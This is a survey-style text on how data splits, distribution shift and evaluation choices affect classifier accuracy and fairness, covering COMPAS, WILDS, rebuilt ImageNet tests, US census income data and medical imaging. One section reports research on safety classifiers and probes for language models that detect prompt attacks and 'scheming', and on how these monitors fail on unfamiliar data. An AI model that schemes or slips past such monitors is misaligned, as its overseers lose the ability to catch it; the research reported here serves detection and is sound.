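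*FairPrep* (2019) offers another explanation: earlier studies had not tuned the settings of their baseline classifiers. In 1,344 runs on credit data with 16 random seeds, tuning often made a classifier more accurate and its fairness results less variable. But tuning cannot remove sampling error. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) repeated ten-fold cross-validation on German credit records with 10,000 random divisions, and comparisons between fairness methods were still unstable.

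Training also adds randomness. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that most of the variation in fairness between neural networks came from reshuffling the examples during training. Fairness could change greatly from one pass through the data to the next.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, examined what such variation means for individuals. They divided each data set at random ten times. Each time, they resampled the training part to make 101 training sets, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for the same test cases. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict 0 and B₁ predict 1, it is

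1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

When the 101 models divide evenly on a prediction, their agreement is about 0.5, and when they divide 83 to 18, it is 0.7. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, agreement was below 0.7 for about half of the COMPAS defendants in the test data and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. For that quarter, the prediction depended on which other defendants happened to be in the training data.

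Averaging over models also gave small fairness gaps. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average FPR was 14.7% for non-white and 12.6% for white defendants. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the usual benchmarks are close to fair after allowing for variation between models, and that studies of only a few models can report unfairness that is mostly noise. They found the same in mortgage records with hundreds of thousands of cases. An older version of the Adult census data was an exception, where random forests missed 11.6% of positives among men and 5.3% among women. These results concern classifiers trained on the benchmarks, so they do not settle the dispute over the COMPAS score itself.

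Even if the average gap across models is small, a court that uses only one model could treat groups unequally. For example, if one model's FPR is 8 points higher for black defendants and another's is 8 points higher for white defendants, the average gap is zero. Cooper and colleagues propose letting many models vote and making no prediction when they disagree too much. With random forests and a required self-consistency of 0.75, however, this would leave almost half of the COMPAS defendants without a prediction.

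An analyst who can choose how to split the data can pick a split that supports a preferred conclusion. To guard against this, *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) repeats its statistical test over many random splits and requires the median p-value to be below half the usual significance threshold. Repetition does not make the usual confidence intervals reliable. Roth found that nominal 95% intervals, calculated in the standard way from five folds, contained the AUC on a large held-out sample only 55% of the time. The standard formula treats the folds as independent, although their training sets overlap.

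### How much the split matters in different data

The results for the county records that Cerqua and colleagues studied fall between those for Roth's tables and the malware data. Random forests that forecast falls in income had an average AUC of 0.759 with temporal leakage and 0.708 without it. Leakage here includes using figures from the same year as the outcome, so the split explains only part of the difference.

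| Data | Measure | Score with leakage or a looser split | Score with a stricter split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tables with timestamps (Roth) | AUC | 0.023 higher on average | – |
| US counties (Cerqua and colleagues) | AUC | 0.759 | 0.708 |
| Removal of code (Gurov) | Concordance | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Android malware, DREBIN (Pendlebury and colleagues) | F1 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The malware figures look worst partly because F1 depends on the threshold and on prevalence, while AUC and concordance measure only ranking.

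Roth's results support random splits for tables of independent rows, where choosing models on the test data is a greater danger than ignoring time. They do not show that most data sets have independent rows. Of the 1,853 data sets that Roth searched for dates, 1,724 had no column with a time-related name, so the time experiment could not include them. Publishers of benchmark data also usually remove columns that identify people or customers. Roth could test a split by group on only one data set, about clicks on advertisements, where the random split raised the AUC by 0.01. A table without names or dates may still contain several rows per person, and its users then cannot directly measure how much a random split inflates the score.

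A random split can be appropriate even when examples share an origin. Suppose a team has recorded the outcomes for half the files in its old commits and wants to estimate the outcomes for the rest. A split by file matches that task, so a score like Gurov's 0.83 would be relevant. The same score would be misleading if the team wanted predictions about new commits.

### One dimension at a time

A structured split imitates deployment only along the dimension it holds out. If the invented clinic tests its classifier on last year's patients, it measures accuracy in a new year at the same clinic, not at a new branch. Gurov's forward test likewise includes projects that supplied training data. Holding out whole projects gave the lowest scores, but it measures how well the model transfers to unfamiliar projects. A split can hold out both later years and new units, though Cerqua and colleagues warn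 that this may be too restrictive for some purposes.

A structured split also does not prevent leakage through the features. Korkmaz simulated 40 people with three records each and held out whole people. The AUC was 0.54, close to guessing. Adding a feature calculated from each person's own outcomes raised the AUC to 0.92 under the same split.

Even when the data are split along the right dimension, a test covers only the conditions in the held-out data. Cerqua and colleagues' main forecasting test held out 2016 to 2019, and random forests without temporal leakage had an average AUC of 0.708. For 2009, the year of the Great Recession, they averaged 0.442, worse than guessing. Models with leakage still averaged 0.692 for that year because they could use information from the recession they were supposed to forecast.

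## Accuracy on benchmarks that hold out whole places, times or groups

Researchers can compare results on a structured split only if they all use the same one. A benchmark provides a public data set with a fixed split into training and test data and a fixed measure of success. For the ten data sets in WILDS, Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and applied three criteria. The shift had to be realistic, the training data had to come from several domains so that a method could learn what varies between them, and standard classifiers had to do substantially worse after the shift.

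A low score on the target can also mean that the target cases are harder for any classifier. Ears of wheat, for example, are harder to detect where the plants grow densely, so a detector trained on European fields might do worse in North America even if its training data had included North American fields. Where possible, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on a mixture of source and target data and tested both classifiers on the same target cases. If the second does much better, the shift caused at least part of the drop.

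### A new hospital

The tumour data set, Camelyon17-WILDS, has about 450,000 small images from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier must detect breast cancer that has spread to the node. Half of the images show a tumour, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Koh and colleagues trained the classifier on images from three hospitals, chose its settings using a fourth and tested it on the fifth.

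| Hospital | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% |
| The fourth hospital | 84.9% |
| The fifth hospital | 70.3% |

The 93.2% figure is probably inflated, because those test images come from the same slides as the training images. But the fifth hospital's images are not unusually hard. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Earlier research suggests the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

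The size of the drop depends on which hospital is held out. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its images looked the most distinctive. Accuracy there also varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten otherwise identical training runs.

### Satellite images of a later period

FMoW-WILDS contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. Koh and colleagues trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images of new locations, some from the same years and some from 2016 onwards.

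| Region | Accuracy, before 2013 | Accuracy, 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

On the earlier images, the classifier was more accurate in Africa than in the Americas, Asia or Europe. A developer who checked every region on data from the training years would have had no warning that Africa would later have by far the lowest accuracy. Oceania had the fewest training images but the highest accuracy in the later period, so a shortage of training images does not fully explain Africa's result. Koh and colleagues suggest that African buildings and land use may be more distinctive and may have changed more. When they replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%.

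### Where the scores stand now

These scores come from standard networks of 2021, so they don't represent the current state of the art. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports higher tumour scores from the same year, with some networks reaching about 95% at the fifth hospital. Koh and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same slides in which randomly altering the stain colours during training closed the gap between hospitals.

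It is harder to know whether a held-out domain is new to a large pretrained model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined other standard benchmarks using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP was highly accurate without any training for the task, and the benchmarks' domains were not well separated. The paper concludes that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data already contained similar or identical images. A small drop in accuracy on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a pretrained model can handle an unfamiliar hospital.

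### Methods designed for shifts

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for shifts, which generally did no better than ordinary training. Their accuracy at the fifth hospital was between 59.5% and 68.4%. The exception was a data set of online comments, in which the classifier detects abuse and the groups are defined by the identities a comment mentions. Ordinary training averaged 92.2% accuracy over all comments but only 56.0% in the worst group, which Group DRO raised to 70.0%. This fits the theory, since Group DRO prepares a classifier only for new mixtures of known groups.

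Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, made a larger comparison of 20 methods on 12 data sets, training over 10,000 models. They distinguish four problems:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most waterbirds in the training photographs are over water, but not those in the target |
| Attribute imbalance | The training data contain few X-rays of one group of patients |
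| Class imbalance | Few training cases have the disease |
| Attribute generalization | The target has backgrounds that never occur in training |

Existing methods helped with some of these problems but not others. Yang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as the PPV. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the groups are the ill and the healthy. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, worst-group accuracy is 60% and the PPV is 57%. If lowering the threshold raises the TPR to 80% and the FPR to 20%, worst-group accuracy rises to 80% but the PPV falls to 31%.

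Many of these methods need labelled examples of every group to choose their settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an experiment whose validation data included only two examples from a minority group. If 100 candidate models each had a 50% chance of classifying each example correctly, about 25 would get both right by luck. The study found that validation scores greatly overestimated accuracy on the test data. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class requires no group labels, and Yang and colleagues found that it works surprisingly well.

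### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and paid online workers to confirm the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

They divide such a drop into three parts:

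old score − new score = (old score − source accuracy) + (source accuracy − target accuracy) + (target accuracy − new score)

The first part is the effect of overusing the old test set, the second is the effect of distribution shift, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about 1 percentage point.

Recht and colleagues argue that overuse is an unlikely explanation, because it should have made gains smaller on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.7 points on the rebuilt one. These results do not rule out overuse that lowers every model's score on the new test by the same number of points.

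"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" favors the explanation that accuracy drops on its new test because the new images are slightly harder. It supports this with three versions of the test, drawn from the same pool of photographs, that differ in how often workers had matched an image to its label.

| Images in the new test | Average share of workers who selected an image | Change in average accuracy |
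|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images averaged 71%, so the matched version should have been about as easy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was not. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the shares were imprecise, and matching on an imprecise measure introduces bias.

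Suppose 90% of workers would select an easy image and 60% would select a hard one. Easy images make up 80% of the original test set but 20% of the new pool. Among images that eight of ten workers selected, about 86% of the original ones are easy, compared with 29% of the new ones. The new images are therefore harder on average, even though the same share of workers selected them.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image and found averages of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Their result supports the view that the new images were harder, and they attribute most of the drop to how those images were selected.

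### Why source accuracy predicts the ranking

Recht and colleagues found that a model's old score predicted its new one almost perfectly. Miller and colleagues tested how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, measured each on source and target data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The points often lay close to a straight line after they transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ:

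Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + v

The fit is measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect line.

| Source and target | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNet and its rebuilt test | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt test | 0.997 |
| FMoW-WILDS, earlier and later images | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from old and new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

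On satellite images, the relation holds for accuracy in the worst region, not just overall accuracy. Models pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate in both periods but stayed on the same line as the other models.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy is

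Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹ leaves a linear function of s. Two test sets with different μ and σ give two linear functions of the same s, so each is a linear function of the other. For example, if σ is zero in both sets and the target images are harder by 0.5, then u = 1 and v = −0.5. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the source then gets 87% on the target, and one with 80% gets 63%.

A random split can therefore identify the better classifier without showing how accurate it will be in use. Any line with a positive slope preserves the ranking, but predicting accuracy also requires u and v, which source data do not provide. The ranking is only approximate for models with similar scores. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, the model that originally ranked first came third, and the one that originally ranked fourth came first.

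*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating the line without target labels by measuring how often two neural networks give the same answer as each other, first on source data and then on target data. Where accuracies follow a line, these rates of agreement tend to follow nearly the same one. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), an agreement method ranked models almost correctly on two shifts, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. But a high rank correlation does not mean the predicted accuracies are close to the true ones.

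### Exceptions to the linear relation

The tumour images are a clear exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the fifth hospital. These models would look equally good on a random split, although some do no better than guessing at the fifth hospital.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. In such cases, researchers who keep only the models with the best source scores will miss the best ones for the target and won't notice the inverse relation.

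In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause a reversal. A flexible model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to features unrelated to the true class. This may do little harm on the source but cause errors when those features change.

A good overall fit can also hide a reversal within part of the target. For example, two classifiers might be tested on a target in which 20% of images have an unusual background.

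| | Source | Ordinary target images | Unusual target images | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| Classifier B | 80% | 75% | 50% | 70% |

One classifier can be more accurate than another on the source data and on the target data as a whole, but less accurate on a subset of unusual images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for target examples that the models with the best source accuracy got wrong, separating out those that were merely difficult. They found coherent groups of images on which higher source accuracy did not go with higher target accuracy. Because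 the search selects for failure, it shows that such groups exist but not how often a user would encounter one.

Good performance on one shifted test set does not guarantee good performance on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) measured how language models' scores on different shifted test sets correlate after controlling for performance on the source data. The correlation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models.

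### Safety classifiers for language models

Companies use classifiers to detect harmful requests to language models, and attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. Some classifiers take the text itself as input. Others, called probes, take the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes the text.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained probes on 18 data sets of attacks and harmless prompts, using four language models. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than a test that held out one whole data set at a time, probably because each data set has its own style. A classifier identified a prompt's data set 96.6% of the time, and if a data set consists mostly of attacks, recognizing its style is enough to label most of its prompts correctly.

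*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports larger drops. Its probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other data sets. Accuracy can fall close to zero, far below guessing, when a data set contains only harmful prompts and the probe marks them all as harmless.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports probes that transferred better. They worked relatively well on three new data sets but had low PPV, which the paper attributes mainly to different definitions of harm. If the source's labellers would have called a request harmful but the target's labellers accept it, a probe that applies the rule it learned produces a false positive. This is concept shift, and training the probe to recognize the original kind of harm better would not fix it.

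One remedy is to train on more varied data. Koh and colleagues found that this helped modestly with product reviews. A classifier trained on reviews from four product categories was usually more accurate on new categories than one trained on the same number of book reviews. For safety classifiers, the evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared one classifier trained with six additional data sets to a group of six classifiers trained with one each, where the group flagged a conversation if any of the six did. The single classifier reliably detected more cases of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. For some other kinds of misbehaviour, the more varied training made little difference or reduced the TPR.

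Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, collected 32,460 human-labelled examples covering 15 categories of unsafe content and found that learning to detect one threat can interfere with detecting another. Their system sends each conversation to a classifier that specializes in the relevant threat, and it did better on unfamiliar data than the single classifiers they compared it with.

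### Shifts that caused little or no drop

Koh and colleagues also describe data sets that they left out of WILDS, often because the shift made little difference. A classifier that identified vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs in photographs from New York was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% accurate in California. Another, trained on photographs from all times of day, scored slightly higher on those not taken in daylight. A classifier trained on product reviews up to 2013 was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate on reviews from later years than one trained on reviews from those years.

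Koh and colleagues also found a large gap between racial groups, which distribution shift did not explain. Using records of police stops in New York, they predicted which pedestrians were carrying an illegal weapon. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, the positive predictive value (PPV) was about 14% for Black pedestrians and 36% for white ones. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not raise their PPV. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

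All ten data sets in WILDS show a substantial drop in performance because Koh and colleagues included only data sets that did. The data sets they left out are also not a random sample of the places where people use classifiers. A hospital therefore cannot estimate how likely its own classifier is to fail by counting the drops in either collection.

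## Fairness measured across states, years and hospitals

On many benchmarks, the classifiers with the highest source accuracy also have the highest target accuracy. Fairness gaps are harder to predict. A classifier that is fair in one state or hospital can be unfair in another while remaining reasonably accurate, and a correction that closes a fairness gap in one location can widen it in another. The evidence comes mainly from American census data, medical images and patient records.

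### The Adult data set and its replacement

Much early research on fairness used the Adult census records, in which the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 300 fairness papers that used them. It traces the 48,842 records to a 1994 survey and finds that the $50,000 threshold was high for that year. The median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for every woman is therefore right about nearly nine women in ten. Logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, so the groups with the lowest incomes seem to get the best predictions.

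Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with each person's actual income and tried thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. Accuracy and fairness gaps both changed substantially with the threshold. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so the small accuracy losses that some methods show on Adult may depend on its unusual $50,000 threshold.

"Retiring Adult" replaces the UCI Adult dataset with data from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The data cover five prediction tasks, all 50 states and Puerto Rico, and the years 2014 to 2018. The income task alone has about 1.66 million records for 2018.

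### From one state to another

Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on one state's income data and tested it in that state and the 49 others. They used boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Both accuracy and the demographic parity gap between racial groups could rise or fall in a new state. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each racial group so that the classifier satisfied demographic parity in the training state, but it could still violate parity in other states. The adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by almost 5 in others.

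A state benefits from a classifier trained on its own labelled data, but if it has none, a nationwide classifier is usually safer than one from another state. When Ding and colleagues trained and adjusted one classifier for the whole country, its accuracy was 79.2%. Separate classifiers for each state, used in the states they were trained on, reached 80.2%, and the gap between White and Black people was below 1 point either way. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, tested single-state classifiers in other states. In their data from 2019, these classifiers generally had larger racial gaps in TPR and FPR than one trained on the rest of the country.

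Small gaps in such comparisons sometimes result from a classifier's errors. The classifier that Ghodsi and colleagues trained on Puerto Rico, where only 12% of people in the data earned over $50,000, had a small TPR gap because it wrongly predicted low incomes for high earners. Some gaps are also nearly impossible to measure because a group is so small. The cleaned data for Montana included only 20 Black people, too few to estimate their rate of positive predictions to within about 20 percentage points.

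### From one year to the next

Ding and colleagues trained a nationwide classifier on data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but its demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps barely changed. Classifiers that they had adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018.

Chen and colleagues got a less reassuring result using the same survey, years and income threshold, though the two studies differ in several other ways. They trained classifiers on one state's 2014 data and applied them to the same state's 2018 data. In their example, accuracy fell and the demographic parity gap grew.

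| | Ding and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whole country | One state |
| Groups | Race | Sex |
| Classifier | Boosted trees | Linear score with a threshold for each sex |
| Demographic parity gap by 2018 | Almost unchanged | Larger |

Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so their results don't show which one matters. Theory does narrow the possibilities, because a fixed classifier's demographic parity gap can change only if the distribution of features changes within a group. Chen and colleagues scored how much each variable shifted between 2014 and 2018, and found about 0.1 for the income label and below 0.01 for every feature.

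Rising pay would produce this pattern. If people keep the same jobs and hours but more of them earn over $50,000, the classifier makes the same predictions, so its demographic parity gap stays the same but its accuracy falls, as Ding and colleagues found. This would be a concept shift, which can change the equal opportunity gap, so the theory did not guarantee that this gap would stay stable too.

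Features may change more within one state than across the country. A new mine might bring many well-paid men into one state while a factory closure drives them out of another, and the two changes would cancel out in national figures. Sampling error is also larger in a single state. Wyoming had 3,154 usable records in 2019. With about half from each sex, the margin of error is around 3 points for the gap in one year and nearly 5 points for the change between two years. For the nationwide racial gap, Ding and colleagues report a margin of 0.2 points.

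Chen and colleagues found that features shifted much more than the label between states. The shift score was 0.26 for race and 0.04 for weekly working hours, but only 0.0001 for income. This pattern is closer to covariate shift, which can change every fairness gap, and it fits the unpredictable results when classifiers move between states. The theory is only approximate on real data, and their bound on the demographic parity gap under covariate shift was useful for only some choices of thresholds.

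Larger and newer data did not reduce the racial gap in TPR. Ding and colleagues compared the 1994 records with about 30 times as many from 2018. The TPR was 58.0% for White people and 46.5% for Black people in 1994, and 66.5% and 51.7% in 2018, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. The two tasks differ slightly, however, because about 37% of people in the 2018 data earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% in 1994.

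### Ten years of surgical predictions

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 records of operations on US veterans to predict death, readmission to hospital and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models quarter by quarter on a total of 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Some of the fairness gaps between Black and White patients, and between women and men, changed over the decade.

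When fairness gaps were drifting, updating the model sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made the gap worse. Davis and colleagues adjusted a model's predicted risks whenever the predictions no longer matched the results for patients as a whole, which happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

An update that corrects a model's average prediction can make its predictions less accurate for a smaller group. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for men, whose true risk is 9%, and 6% for women, which is correct. If nine tenths of the patients are men, the average prediction is 0.9 points too high. Lowering every prediction by 0.9 points brings the prediction for men to 9.1%, which is almost right, but lowers the prediction for women to 5.1%, which is too low.

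Women had only 7.6% of the operations in 2013, so their results are imprecise. At the start, the TPR for pneumonia was 17.9 points lower for women than for men, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 34.4 points. With this much uncertainty, only a large change in the gap would be detectable.

### A skin classifier in another country

Schrouff and colleagues trained a classifier to identify skin conditions from one to six photographs and some information about the patient. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an American telemedicine service and tested it on 1,924 more from the same service and 1,843 from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the classifier's first three suggestions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American cases and 12.86 on the Colombian ones.

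To choose a remedy, a developer needs to know what changed. Comparing the raw data is not enough, because one change can cause another. If patients are older, for example, their skin conditions will differ too. Schrouff and colleagues therefore start with a causal diagram in which age and sex affect which conditions people have, and all three affect the photographs. For each variable, they weight the cases so that that variable's causes have the same distribution in both countries, then test whether the variable still differs.

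Suppose eczema accounts for 30% of cases among younger patients and 10% among older ones in both countries. If 80% of the American patients and 50% of the Colombian patients are younger, eczema makes up 26% of the American cases and 20% of the Colombian ones. Weighting the two age groups equally gives 20% in both countries, so age explains the whole difference in eczema's share of cases. If a difference remained after weighting, something besides age would have to account for it.

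Photographs contain too many numbers to compare directly, so Schrouff and colleagues compared the outputs of a model trained on the American cases. Their tests found differences at every step:

| Variable | Adjusted for | Difference found |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Nothing | Median of 40 in the United States and 44 in Colombia |
| Condition | Age and sex | 3 of 27 categories differed |
| Photographs | Age, sex and condition | The model's outputs differed |

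One visible difference was the number of photographs per case. Among older women with a common type of benign growth, the median was three in the United States and five in Colombia.

Schrouff and colleagues also checked the test on random halves of the same data, where it falsely found a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. When they removed some younger patients with one condition, it correctly identified the changes in age and diagnosis. However, the method depends on a correct diagram, and it cannot detect changes in unrecorded causes, such as living conditions.

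### A correction that backfired

Schrouff and colleagues also moved their classifier for long intensive care stays from general units to cardiac units. Its accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from being at a disadvantage in the general units to being at an advantage in the cardiac units. Measuring only the size of the gap would miss this change.

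The researchers then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap in those units fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points, and the equalized odds gap rose from 5 points to 16. The reversed pattern probably contributed to these increases, since a correction that helps a group in the general units may add to the advantage it already has in the cardiac units.

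The tests again found several changes. Cardiac patients were older, more often male (65% against 50%), and had different illnesses and treatments. After adjusting for these, the tests found no significant difference in laboratory results or in how often patients stayed longer than three days. This pattern resembles covariate shift, which can break equalized odds. The classifier also had no input for why a patient had come to intensive care, and that reason probably influenced everything else in the record.

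One possible remedy is to use only inputs that satisfy the invariance conditions. Schrouff and colleagues found that this would leave the classifier with no inputs.

### Thousands of chest X-ray classifiers

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 classifiers, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They trained the classifiers on X-rays from Boston and tested them on a mixture of five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, which made it possible to compare them under the same shift.

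Their fairness gap is the difference between groups in the rate at which the classifier misses a disease (1 minus the TPR). For recognizing X-rays with no abnormality, they used the FPR instead, because a false positive there means calling a sick patient healthy. On the Boston images, gaps between the oldest and youngest adults reached 30 points. Several methods, including Group DRO, could nearly close some of these gaps with little loss of AUC.

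Yang and colleagues then calculated how well results in Boston predicted results elsewhere. The correlation was high for AUC in all 16 combinations of task and grouping, but it varied widely for the fairness gap.

| Correlation between source gap and target gap | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race. The negative correlation means that classifiers with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, so choosing the classifier that was fairest on the Boston data could be worse than choosing one at random.

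The target data combines collections whose patients differ in age, so a gap between age groups may partly reflect differences between hospitals. About 22% of the Vietnamese images are of children, for example, and the mix of adult ages also varies between collections.

To find where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts. If the classifier's error rate changes by Δ₁ in group 1 and Δ₂ in group 2, then

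target gap = source gap + Δ₁ − Δ₂

They applied this to a classifier trained on Californian X-rays to recognize images with no abnormality. In California, its FPR was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, which was not a statistically significant difference. In Boston, it was 3.2 points higher for women. The FPR had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which gives a gap of −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points, close to the reported 3.2. Making the classifier fairer in California could hardly have prevented the gap in Boston, because the Californian gap was already close to zero.

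The formula is an identity, so it holds for any shift but does not explain the shift. A developer can use it to find the group whose error rate changed most, in this case women, and could then compare women's X-rays and diagnoses between the two hospitals.

On the source data, among classifiers that recognized images with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict arises when prevalence differs between groups.

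### Why equalized odds did not hold

If only prevalence had changed within groups, a fixed classifier would have kept its TPR and FPR in every group. The skin classifier is the clearest example of more than prevalence changing. The photographs differed between the countries even after Schrouff and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and diagnosis, whereas the theorem assumes no such difference.

The X-ray evidence is less direct. Yang and colleagues found significant shifts in both prevalence and images. Fluid around the lungs appears in 20% of the Boston images, 39% of the Californian ones and 6% of the Spanish ones. But Yang and colleagues compared images within demographic groups without separating sick patients from healthy ones, so the images could differ merely because more patients in one dataset were sick.

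They also chose thresholds that maximize F1, separately for each data set. The best threshold for F1 depends on prevalence, so if they chose a new one for each target, TPR and FPR could change even if neither sick nor healthy people looked different from one data set to another. A hospital that resets its threshold after a change in prevalence loses the theorem's guarantee for the same reason.

These results also cast doubt on the claim by Taturyan and colleagues that changes in group sizes are the primary driver of deployment bias in practice. Such changes alone could not have altered the gaps in the hospital studies, so a method that prepares only for them would not have addressed the problem.

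### Should a model know the patient's group?

Networks trained to diagnose disease from X-rays often learn features that also reveal a patient's age, sex and race. Yang and colleagues measured this by freezing a trained network and training a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from its internal features. The better the classifier predicted the group, the larger the network's fairness gaps tended to be on the source data, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations they highlight.

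They then tested whether this could help a developer choose a classifier without any target data. They compared several rules for choosing among classifiers with a sufficiently high source AUC, across 42 combinations of target, task and grouping. On average, choosing the classifier whose features revealed the least about the group led to smaller target gaps than choosing the one with the smallest source gap. The best of the six training methods was DANN, which trains a second network to predict the group from the main network's features and trains the main network to make that prediction difficult.

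The size of the effect is less certain than the published p-values suggest. Some are below 10⁻⁹⁰, which is smaller than a rank test on 42 results per rule can produce. These values appear to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages of the same results. More resamples would make the p-values even smaller without adding evidence from new hospitals.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found no such pattern. They studied Rad-DINO, a foundation model, meaning it learned general features from a large collection of images and others can adapt it to particular tasks. They kept Rad-DINO fixed and trained diagnostic classifiers on features from different layers. Features from the early layers predicted race least accurately, with an AUC of about 0.87 against 0.95 for the late layers, but the classifiers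 trained on them had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance.

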